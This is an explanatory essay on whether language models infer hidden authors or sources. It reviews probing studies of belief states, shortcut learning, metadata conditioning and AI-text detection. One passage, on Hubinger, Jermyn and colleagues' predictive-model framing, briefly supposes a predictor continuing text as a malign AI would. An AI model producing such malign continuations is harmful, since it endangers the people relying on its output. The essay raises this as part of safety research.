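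To test the predictions, Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on each kind of data and fitted probes, most of them linear, to the embeddings. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, the probes recovered the sequence's mean and precision, even for sequences centred much further from zero than those in training. After ten numbers, a probe could recover the tenth exactly but the earlier nine only loosely, so the embeddings hadn't simply stored the sequence.

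For a hidden Markov model with four states, the probe identified the most probable next state 90.8% of the time. It identified the state on the most likely path through the whole sequence only 59.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the embedding favours information needed for prediction. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the most likely path depends on tokens the network hasn't yet read.

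In their test with a list of sources, the sources were 784 rectangles. Each sequence consisted of points scattered at random inside one rectangle, and the probe had to identify the rectangle. When the rectangles were on an evenly spaced grid, the probe was right 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. On an uneven grid, where some rectangles are harder to tell apart, it was right 66% of the time after 20 points and 88.5% after 50.

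The network doesn't need to store 784 separate probabilities, because the posterior over rectangles depends only on the number of points and how far they extend to the left, right, top and bottom. The network could store those few numbers, and the probe could convert them into the probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the embeddings were arranged by the rectangle's position and size, which fits this explanation well. They didn't alter the embeddings to see whether predictions changed, so the experiments show only what a probe can read from them.

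### Grouping texts by their futures

A predictor can work from any summary that predicts as well as the full text. One answer to how small that summary can be comes from physics, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces it to a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young. They put two histories in the same group, called a causal state, if both give the same probabilities for every possible continuation of any length. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield later proved that no coarser grouping keeps all the predictive information.

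In the two-author corpus, "1", "1, 1, 0" and "0, 1, 1" belong to the same causal state, because d is 1 in each. The causal states are the values of d. With the third author added, "1, 0" and the empty text give the same probabilities for the next token, but their predictions diverge one token later, so they belong to different causal states.

Grouping real writers' texts this way does not sort them by author. If two columnists would continue every text identically, causal states don't distinguish them, and an optimal predictor doesn't need to either. One clinician's posts about hearts and posts about knees fall into different causal states. But if evidence about the author would change the probability of any later token, the causal state must preserve it. An optimal predictor therefore needs at least the author information in the causal states, but it doesn't have to store that information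 as a separate author variable.

Predicting a process can require keeping track of more than producing it does. Producing the two-author corpus requires only choosing an author and then flipping a biased coin, whereas an ideal predictor needs a counter with no upper limit. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe this as typical. A predictor has to learn how the data arise and also infer the source's current state from each new text.

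In 2001, the computer scientists Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh described systems without using hidden states. Their predictive state representation describes a system's present state by a short list of predictions, such as how likely a particular observation is after a particular action. They proved that if n hidden states are enough to describe a system, n predictions are enough too. Text involves no actions, so the predictions are only about future tokens.

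For the two-author corpus, one prediction is enough, the probability q that the next token is "1". It starts at 0.5, and each token updates it:

after a "1": new q = 1 − 0.09 / q

after a "0": new q = 0.09 / (1 − q)

These rules give the same predictions as the counter, but they have no variable for the author or the count. The 0.09 is the probability of the pair "1, 0", which happens to be the same for both authors. Someone who knew the habits of A and B could still convert q into a posterior over the authors, but the predictor never has to do this.

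### When style makes the label redundant

A predictor may not need the label "human or AI". For example, a corpus might be half human and half AI, with 90% of the AI texts and 30% of the human texts written formally. At a certain point, the next word is "moreover" in 8% of formal texts and 1% of casual texts, whoever wrote them.

The label "AI" or "human" is useful to a predictor that knows nothing else about a text, because "moreover" has a probability of about 7% in AI texts and 3% in human ones. But in clearly formal texts the probability is 8% for both, so the label adds nothing. A formal text has only a 75% chance of being by an AI, but an optimal predictor has no reason to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Topic can also make the label redundant. If AI systems write most of a corpus's hotel descriptions and humans write most of its diaries, a predictor that recognises a hotel description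 may gain little from also identifying whether an AI wrote it.

Language models seem to encode topic. In the journal version of their paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared large language models with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats a document as a mixture of topics and ignores word order. They report that the models encode the topic mixtures this method infers, in both natural text and synthetic data. The encoded topic is therefore a plausible substitute for the label, but these results don't show that it makes the label redundant in real text.

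The author label is redundant given the style only if it makes no difference to predicting any later token, which is a strong condition. If AI systems and humans who write formally still differ in their favourite words or typical mistakes, the label or something equivalent can still lower the loss. One could always divide styles finely enough that the label stopped helping, but only a particular AI model would use some of those styles, and a variable for such a style would effectively be an author variable.

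### Carrying a summary or rereading the text

How long a summary has to last depends on the kind of network. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size internal state, so that state has to contain everything that matters for later predictions. Shai and colleagues point out that this follows from a theorem of Shalizi and Crutchfield for any recurrent network that predicts as well as possible. Andreas's encyclopaedia model and the sentiment neuron both come from LSTMs, which are recurrent, so we would expect some lasting summary in both.

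A transformer can reuse what it computed at every earlier position. To predict what follows "1, 1, 0, 1", it could score each "1" as +1 and each "0" as −1, then use its attention mechanism to take the average, which is 0.5. Multiplying by the length, 4, gives d = 2. It could repeat the calculation at the next token. It needs the right value of d at each position, but it can get that value without passing a counter from one position to the next.

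The difference is larger when a clue about the author affects only later predictions. Suppose that a post opens with a phrase that shows the writer is a clinician, and that clinicians and patients would write the next ten words identically. A recurrent network has to carry the clue through those ten words. A transformer could instead attend to the opening phrase when it has to choose between "hypertension" and "high". An experimenter who probed the positions in between might find no estimate of the author there, although the transformer uses one later.

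Whether trained transformers take advantage of this is an empirical question. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is "much less obvious" for transformers than for recurrent networks. They conjecture that a transformer that predicts as well as possible also contains all the information relevant to the future at each position, spread across its layers.

### Belief states in trained transformers

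Experiments with transformers trained on tokens from small hidden Markov models are the best evidence that a transformer's summary takes the form of a posterior, even though other forms could achieve the same loss. The researchers looked for belief states, which are posteriors over the Markov model's hidden states given the tokens so far.

One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that texts can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-number internal state to the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal, including on texts left out of the fit, but did not reproduce it when they shuffled the belief states among the texts.

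Another process repeatedly generates two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first digit doesn't affect the probability of the second, but a predictor needs both for the third. The transformer's internal states at each position, with all layers combined, reflected the full belief state, even though the transformer could have waited and looked back at the earlier digits. Distances between the internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole belief state.

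This second process matters more than the fractal because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities and the belief state are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe that finds one will find the other. The two-author corpus has the same property, since q = 0.1 + 0.8 × (the probability of A). Linear probes can't show whether a network trained on such data represents a hidden source or only its own predictions.

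Shai and colleagues also note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They expect transformers to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest such model. Those states are whatever a compact description of the data requires, and needn't correspond to anything that existed when someone wrote the text. A belief state is therefore closer to Littman, Sutton and Singh's list of predictions than to a guess about a person. A linear representation of belief states isn't necessary either. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the three-digit process perfectly without one.

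The paper suggests applying its theory to individual writers by treating each user in a training corpus as a separate process. A model would then have to work out both which user is writing and what state that user's process is in. The paper doesn't test this proposal.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues later tested whether a belief state divides into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), they ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the division. A single belief state over all combinations of the processes' hidden states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states need only 10 in total. During training, the transformer's internal states shrank to about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another,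 networks still learned the separate version first, even though it made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that author information stays implicit. If the author behaved like one of those five processes, a network might well give it its own subspace. But authors are tied to their topics in a way that the five processes were not, since cardiologists, for example, write about hearts. Each process's belief state also corresponded one-to-one with predictions of its share of the next token, so the experiment doesn't distinguish beliefs about sources from beliefs about outputs.

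In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six open language models rather than toy networks. They built on a 2025 finding by Dai and colleagues that such models can learn to predict hidden Markov models from the prompt alone. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

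They also ran the kind of intervention the earlier experiments lacked. When they shifted the internal states at the last ten positions towards the belief state of a different text, the model's predictions moved towards those appropriate to that text. Shifting them towards a random belief state didn't have this effect.

The main model's predictions, however, were typically only as accurate as those of a predictor that uses just the last three to five letters, although its internal states contained more information. Probes also scored surprisingly well on some sequences without the long-range structure they were meant to detect. A belief state determines next-token probabilities, among other things, so the intervention may have worked through those probabilities alone. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

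Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, comes closest to studying a hidden style in ordinary prose. He had a language model write text while he pushed its internal state in one of eight unrelated directions, which he treated as points on a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then switched to one of its two neighbours. He trained a small transformer from scratch on this text. A linear probe identified the active direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to the writing model's probabilities. The probe's best R² for predicting the full belief state was 0.49.

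A second transformer, trained on text where the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first transformer's score therefore came from recognising the current direction in recent words, and little came from knowing which direction tends to follow which. The first transformer still learned something about the order. Part of the variation among its average internal states for the eight directions traced a ring, and the true ordering fitted best of the 2,520 possible ones. The directions had been chosen to be unrelated, so the arrangement reflects which directions tend to follow which, as one would expect of a summary built for prediction. Jerpelea didn't alter these internal states, so it isn't clear how much the transformer's predictions depended on them.

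Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that networks hold only word statistics. Training often produces a representation that a simple probe can read as a posterior, and in large models, changing that representation changes the predictions. But good probe results don't guarantee that the representation is coherent. *Beliefs in feedback* cites a 2024 finding that models can pass the standard tests for a world model and still have an incoherent one. Also, none of the hidden sources was a human author, and Jerpelea's result suggests that the match becomes much looser when the hidden source is only one of many things that shape a sentence.

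### Recovery up to a transformation

A more theoretical line of work tries to prove that next-token prediction recovers hidden concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* models text as the product of concepts such as topic and sentiment, and an author could be one of them. Its theorem relates a network's final internal state to the posterior over all combinations of concepts:

internal state ≈ A × (log posterior of each combination) + b

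Here A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. If the theorem applied to authors exactly as stated, a good predictor would contain the logarithm of the posterior, mixed with other things in a fixed way.

The conditions are demanding. The text and the next token together must nearly determine which concepts are present. That may be reasonable for the topic of a long article, but less so for the author of an anonymous paragraph. The concepts must also account for all the information the text provides about the next token, so they have to include grammar and subject matter as well as authorship.

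It is also uncertain how much the matrix A preserves. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the transformation invertible, which would mean that one could undo it and recover every log posterior. The full text of another version calls it only linear, which is the safer claim. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while the main model in the experiments by Balcells and colleagues has 4,096 numbers at each position. A matrix that maps a million numbers to four thousand can't be undone in general, though it might be for posteriors that vary in only a few ways. Getting the author's posterior from the log posteriors would take a further step, because it requires adding the probabilities of all combinations that include that author, and adding probabilities isn't a linear operation on their logarithms.

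A network's predictions don't determine which part of its state represents the author. In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) proves that applying any invertible linear transformation to a network's final state, and adjusting the output layer to match, leaves all token probabilities unchanged. Suppose one number in the state measures evidence about the author and another measures evidence about the topic. A second network could store their sum and difference instead. It would have the same loss on every text, but neither of its numbers would be about the author alone.

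A linear probe could still recover the author from the second network by averaging the two numbers. Hong's theorem is therefore much more of a problem for claims about individual neurons than for claims about directions in the internal state. But it does mean that the loss can't determine whether the directions for author and topic are at right angles or nearly parallel. If networks keep these directions apart, as the five-process experiment suggests they might, the cause must be how training works rather than the requirements of accurate prediction.

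Hong's definition of a summary is also weaker than that of causal states, because the summary has to be sufficient only for the next token. The network may discard anything that doesn't affect that token's probability, but it may also keep information that the output layer doesn't use. If a probe found the author in that unused information, it would be reading something that plays no role in predicting the token.

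People who describe predictors as inferring hidden causes don't always mean that the predictor contains variables for those causes. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest thinking of a predictive model as a sort of Bayes net, a network of linked variables, some hidden, that represent aspects of the world. In this picture, conditioning on a text means using "back inference" to find the hidden states most likely to have produced it. A commenter on the online version objected that this was an extremely strong assumption. One of the authors replied that they didn't expect the model to implement a Bayes net or literal back inference, and that both were "just conceptual handles for thinking about how a predictor might work".

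That reply leaves their safety argument mostly intact. If a predictor continues a text as a malign AI would, the continuation is just as dangerous whether it comes from a posterior over authors or from something like a counter. The distinction matters more to anyone hoping to prevent this by finding and changing the author variable, since there may be no single place to make the change.

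## The case that learned shortcuts can replace author inference

An ideal predictor has to keep any author information that affects later tokens, but real networks fall short. They might lose some of this information and still predict well by matching the current text to similar text. On this view, authors affect what comes next, but a network can learn the resulting patterns without estimating the author.

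### Two routes to a prediction

Suppose a network receives three pairs of numbers, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and has to predict the partner of 2.5. It could infer the rule that the second number is twice the first, and answer 5. Or it could average the second numbers of the two closest pairs, (2, 4) and (3, 6), which also gives 5. The two methods give different answers for a number far from the examples. For 10, the rule gives 20 and the closest pair gives 6.

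Both routes are possible in text too. If a post contains "colour" and "favour" and the next word begins with "neighbo", a network could infer that the writer uses British spelling and complete the word as "neighbour". It could instead copy the "our" ending from the earlier words. Transformers often develop components called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a post mentions "Dr Okafor" near the start, an induction head can complete a later "Dr" with "Okafor" no matter who is writing.

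Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, suggest that matching comes more naturally to transformers. Attention has almost the same mathematical form as kernel regression, which predicts a new case from a weighted average of similar earlier cases. They cite some studies that found transformers matching, and others that found them inferring a "task vector" from examples and then using it. They suspected that a tendency to match was why transformers often fail on cases unlike their training data, as the closest-pair method does for 10.

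### Forcing a transformer to summarise first

To test this suspicion, they trained two kinds of model from scratch with the same number of parameters. Each received a set of examples and then a query. In the standard transformer, the query could attend directly to every example. In the other kind, one network compressed the examples into a short list of numbers, and a second network received only those numbers and the query, so it couldn't match the query to individual examples.

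In the regression tasks, the hidden variable was a rule for turning inputs into outputs, such as the weights in a linear formula. The classification tasks used similar rules to sort inputs into classes. The hidden variables in three further tasks had several parts:

- the rules behind a visual puzzle from IQ tests;
- the causal structure that determines how potions transform stones in a task called Alchemy;
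- the set of genes that biologists had switched off in a real experiment.

On new data that resembled the training data, all the models did about equally well, with the standard transformer slightly ahead. The harder tests went beyond the training data. For regression and classification, the queries had three times the spread of those in training. For the other three tasks, the training data covered every part of the hidden variable, but not the combinations used in the test.

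Mittal and colleagues expected the summary to help on these harder tests, but it gave no general advantage. In regression, every model did much worse than on familiar data, though the standard transformer's performance fell slightly less than the others'. In classification and on the unseen combinations, all the models did fairly well, and about equally well.

The models with a summary had usually found the right variable. In most tasks a linear probe could read it accurately from the summary, and extra training to predict it brought almost no improvement. But the second network used the variable poorly. When the researchers replaced that network with the true formula, performance outside the training range improved greatly, and most tasks became easy. The main exception was a task in which the hidden variable was all the weights of a small neural network, which the researchers think were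 too difficult to infer from the examples.

They also applied the change test for an explicit variable to both kinds of model, searching for a component they could alter so that predictions would fit a different value of the hidden variable. They found one in the summary but not in the standard transformer. This is the experiment's best evidence for shortcuts, because the standard transformer generally predicted at least as well even though the search found no such variable in it. However, the search may have missed a variable that was spread across layers and positions.

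These results are only loosely relevant to language models. Each model made one prediction about one query, and the researchers stress that they weren't training on next-token prediction. A language model predicts at every position in running text, so it can reuse one estimate of the author hundreds of times, which makes the estimate more useful. It also relies heavily on patterns stored in its weights during training, whereas the models in these experiments had to learn each new rule from the examples in their input.

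### Tests on running sequences

Some of the same researchers later ran a test closer to language modelling. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of four sizes to predict every token in sequences from about 12,000 hidden Markov models, all built from shared parts. They could calculate the best possible prediction at each position exactly.

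Transformers of every size tested matched the ideal predictor at the very start of a sequence, did noticeably worse after a few tokens, and then gradually improved as the source became clear. The researchers think the networks memorise token statistics for very short openings, a shortcut that soon fails because the number of possible openings grows exponentially with length. If this explanation is right, the networks relied on a shortcut when the source was most uncertain and came closer to proper inference once the sequence had nearly identified the source.

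Gagnon and colleagues also built a predictor that separates inference from prediction. One network proposes several candidate summaries of the hidden source, another predicts the next token under each, and the predictor averages the results. This brought the predictions of a transformer with 1.1 million parameters closer to the ideal, and with five candidates it did about as well as an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million. But that comparison excludes the size of the network that proposes the candidates, which the researchers had deliberately made larger than necessary. For their largest transformer, the separated version was worse than the ordinary one however many candidates it used. These results are some evidence that explicit inference helps a network that is too small for its task, but little evidence that it helps one that already fits the data well.

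Two theoretical studies from 2026 are more favourable to inference. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that optimal prediction in its model of a transformer involves inferring a hidden variable that all the examples share. In that model, though, information from the examples reaches the query only through a single internal summary, which rules out direct matching by design. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies synthetic sequences in which hidden weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next, and argues that transformers learn to infer these weights from the sequence itself. The weights describe which tokens matter, not who produced them, so a network could infer them and still have no estimate of the author.

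### The most that an author label can add

Even if author inference matters a lot, knowing the author can only slightly improve the predictions of a model that already makes the best use of the text.

Suppose a million authors are equally likely to have written a document. As with two authors, the predictor gives the whole document at least one millionth of the probability it has under the true author. Telling the predictor who the author is can therefore reduce the log loss by at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.02 bits per token.

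The general rule is:

average saving per document = I(document; author) ≤ H(author)

Here I is the mutual information between document and author, and H is the entropy of the author label, the average number of bits needed to specify the author before seeing any text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, derive the corresponding result for labels in general. Providing a label reduces the lowest possible loss by exactly the information the label adds to the context about the coming text. For an author label, summing these reductions over every token gives I(document; author).

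| Label | Most it can save per document | Per token, over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI, with 99% human | 0.08 bits | 0.00008 bits |
| Human or AI, equally common | 1 bit | 0.001 bits |
| One of a million equally likely authors | 19.9 bits | 0.02 bits |
| One of eight billion equally likely people | 32.9 bits | 0.033 bits |

Evidence about the author can still improve prediction greatly, because this ceiling limits only the further gain from being told who the author is. Suppose a predictor that doesn't use this evidence loses 0.3 bits more per token than one given the author's identity, or 300 bits more over 1,000 tokens. A predictor that starts with a million candidates and updates on the text loses at most 20 bits more in total than one given the author's identity, so it recovers at least 280 of the 300 bits from the text alone. Similarly, evidence about which of two authors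 was writing 1s and 0s saved about 52 bits, and being told the author could save at most one more.

An author label is most useful early in a document, before the text provides much evidence about the author. A saving of 20 bits would average one bit per token over a 20-token document, but in a long document the label soon becomes redundant. A small benefit from the label is therefore not evidence that a model uses shortcuts, because a model that inferred authors perfectly would also benefit very little.

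A benefit above the ceiling, such as a human-or-AI label that saved five bits per document on average, would show that the model had been failing to use evidence already in the text. But this inference depends on what the label contains. Castillo and colleagues train models with labels that describe features of the coming text, and they supply new labels for each segment of a document. Their larger model uses a vocabulary of 844 features. Such labels can save far more bits than an author's name because they describe the words the model is about to predict.

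### Supplying the author's earlier writing

The calculation also assumes that the predictor knows how each of the million authors writes. A name helps little if the model has never encountered that person's work. Giving the model some of that person's earlier writing can still help, and can save more than 20 bits, because the new text may repeat its facts, opinions and phrases.

Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, tested this with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on eight tasks, such as predicting a review's star rating or estimating a blogger's age. Including each author's earlier texts in fine-tuning raised scores on the four review tasks by 1.1 to 3.9 points compared with fine-tuning without them. It also raised the correlation between estimated and actual age from 0.88 to 0.92. Scores for recognising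 sentiment and political stance in tweets fell slightly, but few of those tweets came with any earlier writing by the same person.

Without fine-tuning, the model benefited much less from the author's earlier texts. When the researchers put those texts into the prompt of the instruction-tuned version, scores rose on three tasks and fell on three. When they trained only a linear classifier on the original model's internal states, adding the texts lowered scores on all six tasks that concerned a single document.

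The researchers then continued pre-training the original model on text from about 118,000 authors, with each author's documents joined together. With the earlier texts included, the linear classifier now did better on all eight tasks. It also outscored a classifier on a control model trained on the same documents without joining them. The improvement therefore came partly from learning to connect texts by the same author, not only from the additional data.

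A predictor that infers the author well should benefit from more text by the same person without special training, so the mixed results from prompting give the shortcut view some support. But the tasks involve predicting ratings and personal attributes, and don't measure next-token loss. Only earlier work, on a much smaller GPT-2 model, found that author context also improved next-word prediction. Even the fine-tuned model sometimes used the context badly. Given an enthusiastic restaurant review with a true rating of four stars, it predicted one star because the reviewer's earlier reviews were mostly long complaints.

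### Source labels in pretraining

Several groups have trained language models with a label at the start of each document, usually its web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added the website's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, scored as well on benchmarks as a model trained without domains on 240 billion.

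Yet its predictions of ordinary text were no better. Its perplexity (2 raised to the log loss in bits per token) was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data, a difference of about 0.01 bits per token. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes also worked, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

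Other researchers found the benefit less dependable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the benchmark gains from the 90% schedule in their setup. When they mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training, a model given full web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as a baseline did after 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training.

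A follow-up study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that topic and quality labels can help if they are fine-grained enough. Only the full address clearly made the training loss fall faster. The researchers attribute this to copying, since the end of an address often summarises the page and the model can take words straight from it. That improvement is therefore weak evidence about the value of knowing the author.

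The researchers also tested whether probes could tell which of 13 *Guardian* writers wrote an article, using each model's internal state at the 100th token. Models trained with web addresses or fine-grained topic labels did best in an intermediate layer, and the ordinary model did worst. Since writers for the same newspaper often cover different subjects, the probes may have detected topic as well as style.

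The effect of labels on inference is easiest to see in synthetic text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each specified by five yes-or-no choices. Some models received some or all of those choices as labels in half of their training examples, while others received none. Supplying the labels at test time lowered the loss substantially. Without labels at test time, all the models had nearly the same loss, even at individual positions in the text. For example, the loss at position 5 was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the model trained with all five.

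Despite this nearly identical loss, the models differed greatly. Given five tokens of text, linear probes identified the grammar better than chance on the model trained without labels, but not on models trained with three or five labels. The gap largely disappeared for texts of 50 to 100 tokens. The researchers also had the models complete sentences from openings of different lengths. The table gives the percentage of completed sentences that were grammatical.

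| Labels in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| First three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Higuchi and colleagues explain that models given labels in training get less practice at inferring the grammar but learn more about what follows once the grammar is known. The result is strong evidence that a good average loss doesn't guarantee good inference about the source. It is weaker evidence that ordinary language models rely on shortcuts, because they usually get no labels, and the model trained without labels was the one that inferred the grammar from a short opening.

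### Whether the author is the right unit

Another objection is that "author" is the wrong thing to look for. A newspaper article depends on its writer, but also on the paper's house style, an editor, and the date and country of publication. The same doctor may write a discharge letter from a hospital template and an angry restaurant review. If 180 of the letter's 200 tokens come from the template, knowing the template helps predict far more of the letter than knowing the doctor's identity, which can help with only the other 20.

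In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) measured some of these other influences. They trained models on news articles labelled with web address, country and continent, none of which identifies an individual writer. Models that had these labels in training and testing predicted new articles better than models without them. The address alone gave most of the improvement. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this is partly because an address reveals the outlet as well as the region.

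Developers of larger models have also chosen labels other than the author. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model whose training documents began with labels such as content type, language, domain and source. The developers expected these labels to make the text that followed easier to predict. They may have chosen them partly because they were available, since a web page's address is much easier to obtain than its writer's name.

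A defender of author inference can reply that "author" was always shorthand for whatever process produced the text, including the editor and the template. That makes the claim easier to defend but much weaker. If the useful variable is "hospital discharge letter", finding it inside a network doesn't show that the network represents who wrote the letter, or whether a human did. The objection is therefore a good reason to treat the author as one of several overlapping influences on a text, more important in some kinds of text than in others.

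### What a shortcut still has to carry

One reply to the shortcut view is that a shortcut that predicts as well as possible must still keep any author information that affects later tokens, because it has to keep everything in the earlier text that helps predict them.

To see how matching can do this, suppose that a network compares the opening of a medical post with ten similar openings, all equally close. Clinicians wrote eight of them, and seven of those eight continued with "hypertension". Patients wrote the other two, and neither continued that way. The network averages the ten and gives "hypertension" a probability of 0.7. We can write this as:

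0.8 × 7/8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7

This has the same form as the mixture formula. The 0.8 is the share of the matches that clinicians wrote, and it acts as a posterior, although the network has no labels for clinicians or patients. If the network is good at choosing matches, its similarity measure must favour texts by the right kind of author. But the same calculation would work if the matches were grouped by weekday instead, so it doesn't show that the network represents authors separately from everything else that makes two texts similar.

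The reply applies in full only to an optimal predictor. How well it applies to a real one depends on how much the author matters compared with how far the predictor is from the optimum. If ignoring evidence about the author would raise the loss by at least 0.3 bits per token, a model within 0.05 bits of the lowest possible loss can't be ignoring it, but if the increase would be only 0.01 bits, the same model could be ignoring all of it. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary text, so we can't tell from a language model's loss which of these cases it is in.

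## The case that author information can guide prediction and still fail at classification

Training rewards a language model for continuing texts, and very few of those texts include a question about who wrote an earlier passage. A network could therefore use evidence about the author in many of its predictions and still answer "who wrote this?" badly. It may never have learned which label goes with the pattern in the text that it uses for prediction. It may not use the part of its internal state that holds the pattern when it answers. Or turning the pattern into a label may take more computation than the readout can do.

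### How a good predictor can give a bad answer

In the two-author corpus, a good predictor can use d, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. After "1, 1, 0, 1", d is 2 and the odds in favour of A are 81 to 1.

Suppose we now ask this predictor whether A or B wrote the text. The names never appeared in training, so nothing in the loss favours answering "A" over "B" when d is positive. The predictor lacks only one bit of information, which one clearly labelled text could supply. Without that bit, a network that bases its answers on d will be right about nearly every long text or wrong about nearly every one, so a score close to 50% suggests a different problem.

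One possible reason is that the network doesn't retrieve the author information when it answers a question about the author. In a transformer, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a question placed after a text can't change the states already computed for that text. The network has to retrieve the relevant information from those states at the positions in the question. It might use a forum writer's expertise to predict whether "hypertension" or "high blood pressure" comes next, but use only the topic to answer who wrote the post, and so attribute every post about blood pressure to a clinician.

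Extracting the author label can also be much harder than predicting the text. Suppose every author has an identification number, and a scrambling function turns this number into a hundred spelling habits. Once each habit has appeared in a text, a predictor can continue them all perfectly without knowing the number. To find the number, it would have to undo the scrambling, perhaps by trying a trillion possibilities, and labelled examples by other authors wouldn't help.

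The label "human or AI" is unlikely to resemble that extreme case. In Laubrock's experiments, simple word counts separated human from AI text as well as probes did, so the label can't have required much computation.

### Information that a readout can use

Mutual information doesn't capture these difficulties, because it measures what someone with unlimited computing power could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing.

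Their alternative is to specify which methods the reader may use. If V is the set of permitted readouts, the usable information about an author in a network's state is:

I_V(state → author) = H_V(author) − H_V(author | state)

H_V(author) is the lowest average log loss that any readout in V can achieve without seeing the state, and H_V(author | state) is the lowest achievable with the state. The difference, called usable information, is the number of bits by which seeing the state reduces this loss. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

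A small example shows how much the choice of V matters. Suppose the state contains two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The numbers match for texts by A and differ for texts by B.

| State | Author |
|---|---|
| +1, +1 | A |
| +1, −1 | B |
| −1, +1 | B |
| −1, −1 | A |

The state determines the author, so the mutual information between them is one bit. But a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, does no better than giving each author a probability of 0.5. Its loss is one bit with or without the state, so the information usable to the probe is zero. A readout that can multiply the numbers recovers the full bit, because their product is +1 for A and −1 for B. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a highly nonlinear code can be rich in information but contain little that a linear readout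 can use.

A network's later layers can multiply the two numbers, so its predictions could depend on the author even though a linear probe finds nothing in an earlier layer. Processing can create usable information, as decoding a message does, although it can never increase mutual information. If one layer held the two numbers and the next held their product, a linear probe would find the author only in the second layer.

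Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that a readout always be able to ignore its input. A model's own answers have no such guarantee, since one prompt with fixed weights gives only one readout, which can do worse than guessing. To apply the definition to prompting, V, the set of allowed readouts, has to include every prompt an experimenter is willing to try, along with the option of ignoring the text. A poor result from one prompt then shows little about what the best prompt could extract.

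Experiments in a different area support this caution. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models gave to the language itself. The answers were generally worse, and they agreed less with the probabilities as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

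### Eight labelled passages

If a model lacks only the label, a few labelled examples should help a lot. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, published in June 2026, the blogger n8programs tested this with 50 human passages and 50 AI passages written to mirror human ones. The models had to answer in one word, with reasoning switched off where possible. GPT-4 scored 52% without examples and 85% with four labelled examples of each kind in the prompt.

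Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, paid for access to the models and supplied the dataset, and its chief executive suggested the idea. The post also recommends Pangram's detector. These ties create no obvious incentive to exaggerate how well general-purpose models do, since those models compete with the detector. The sample is small, but the improvement from 52% to 85% is too large to be chance, as the 95% margins of error are about 10 and 7 points respectively.

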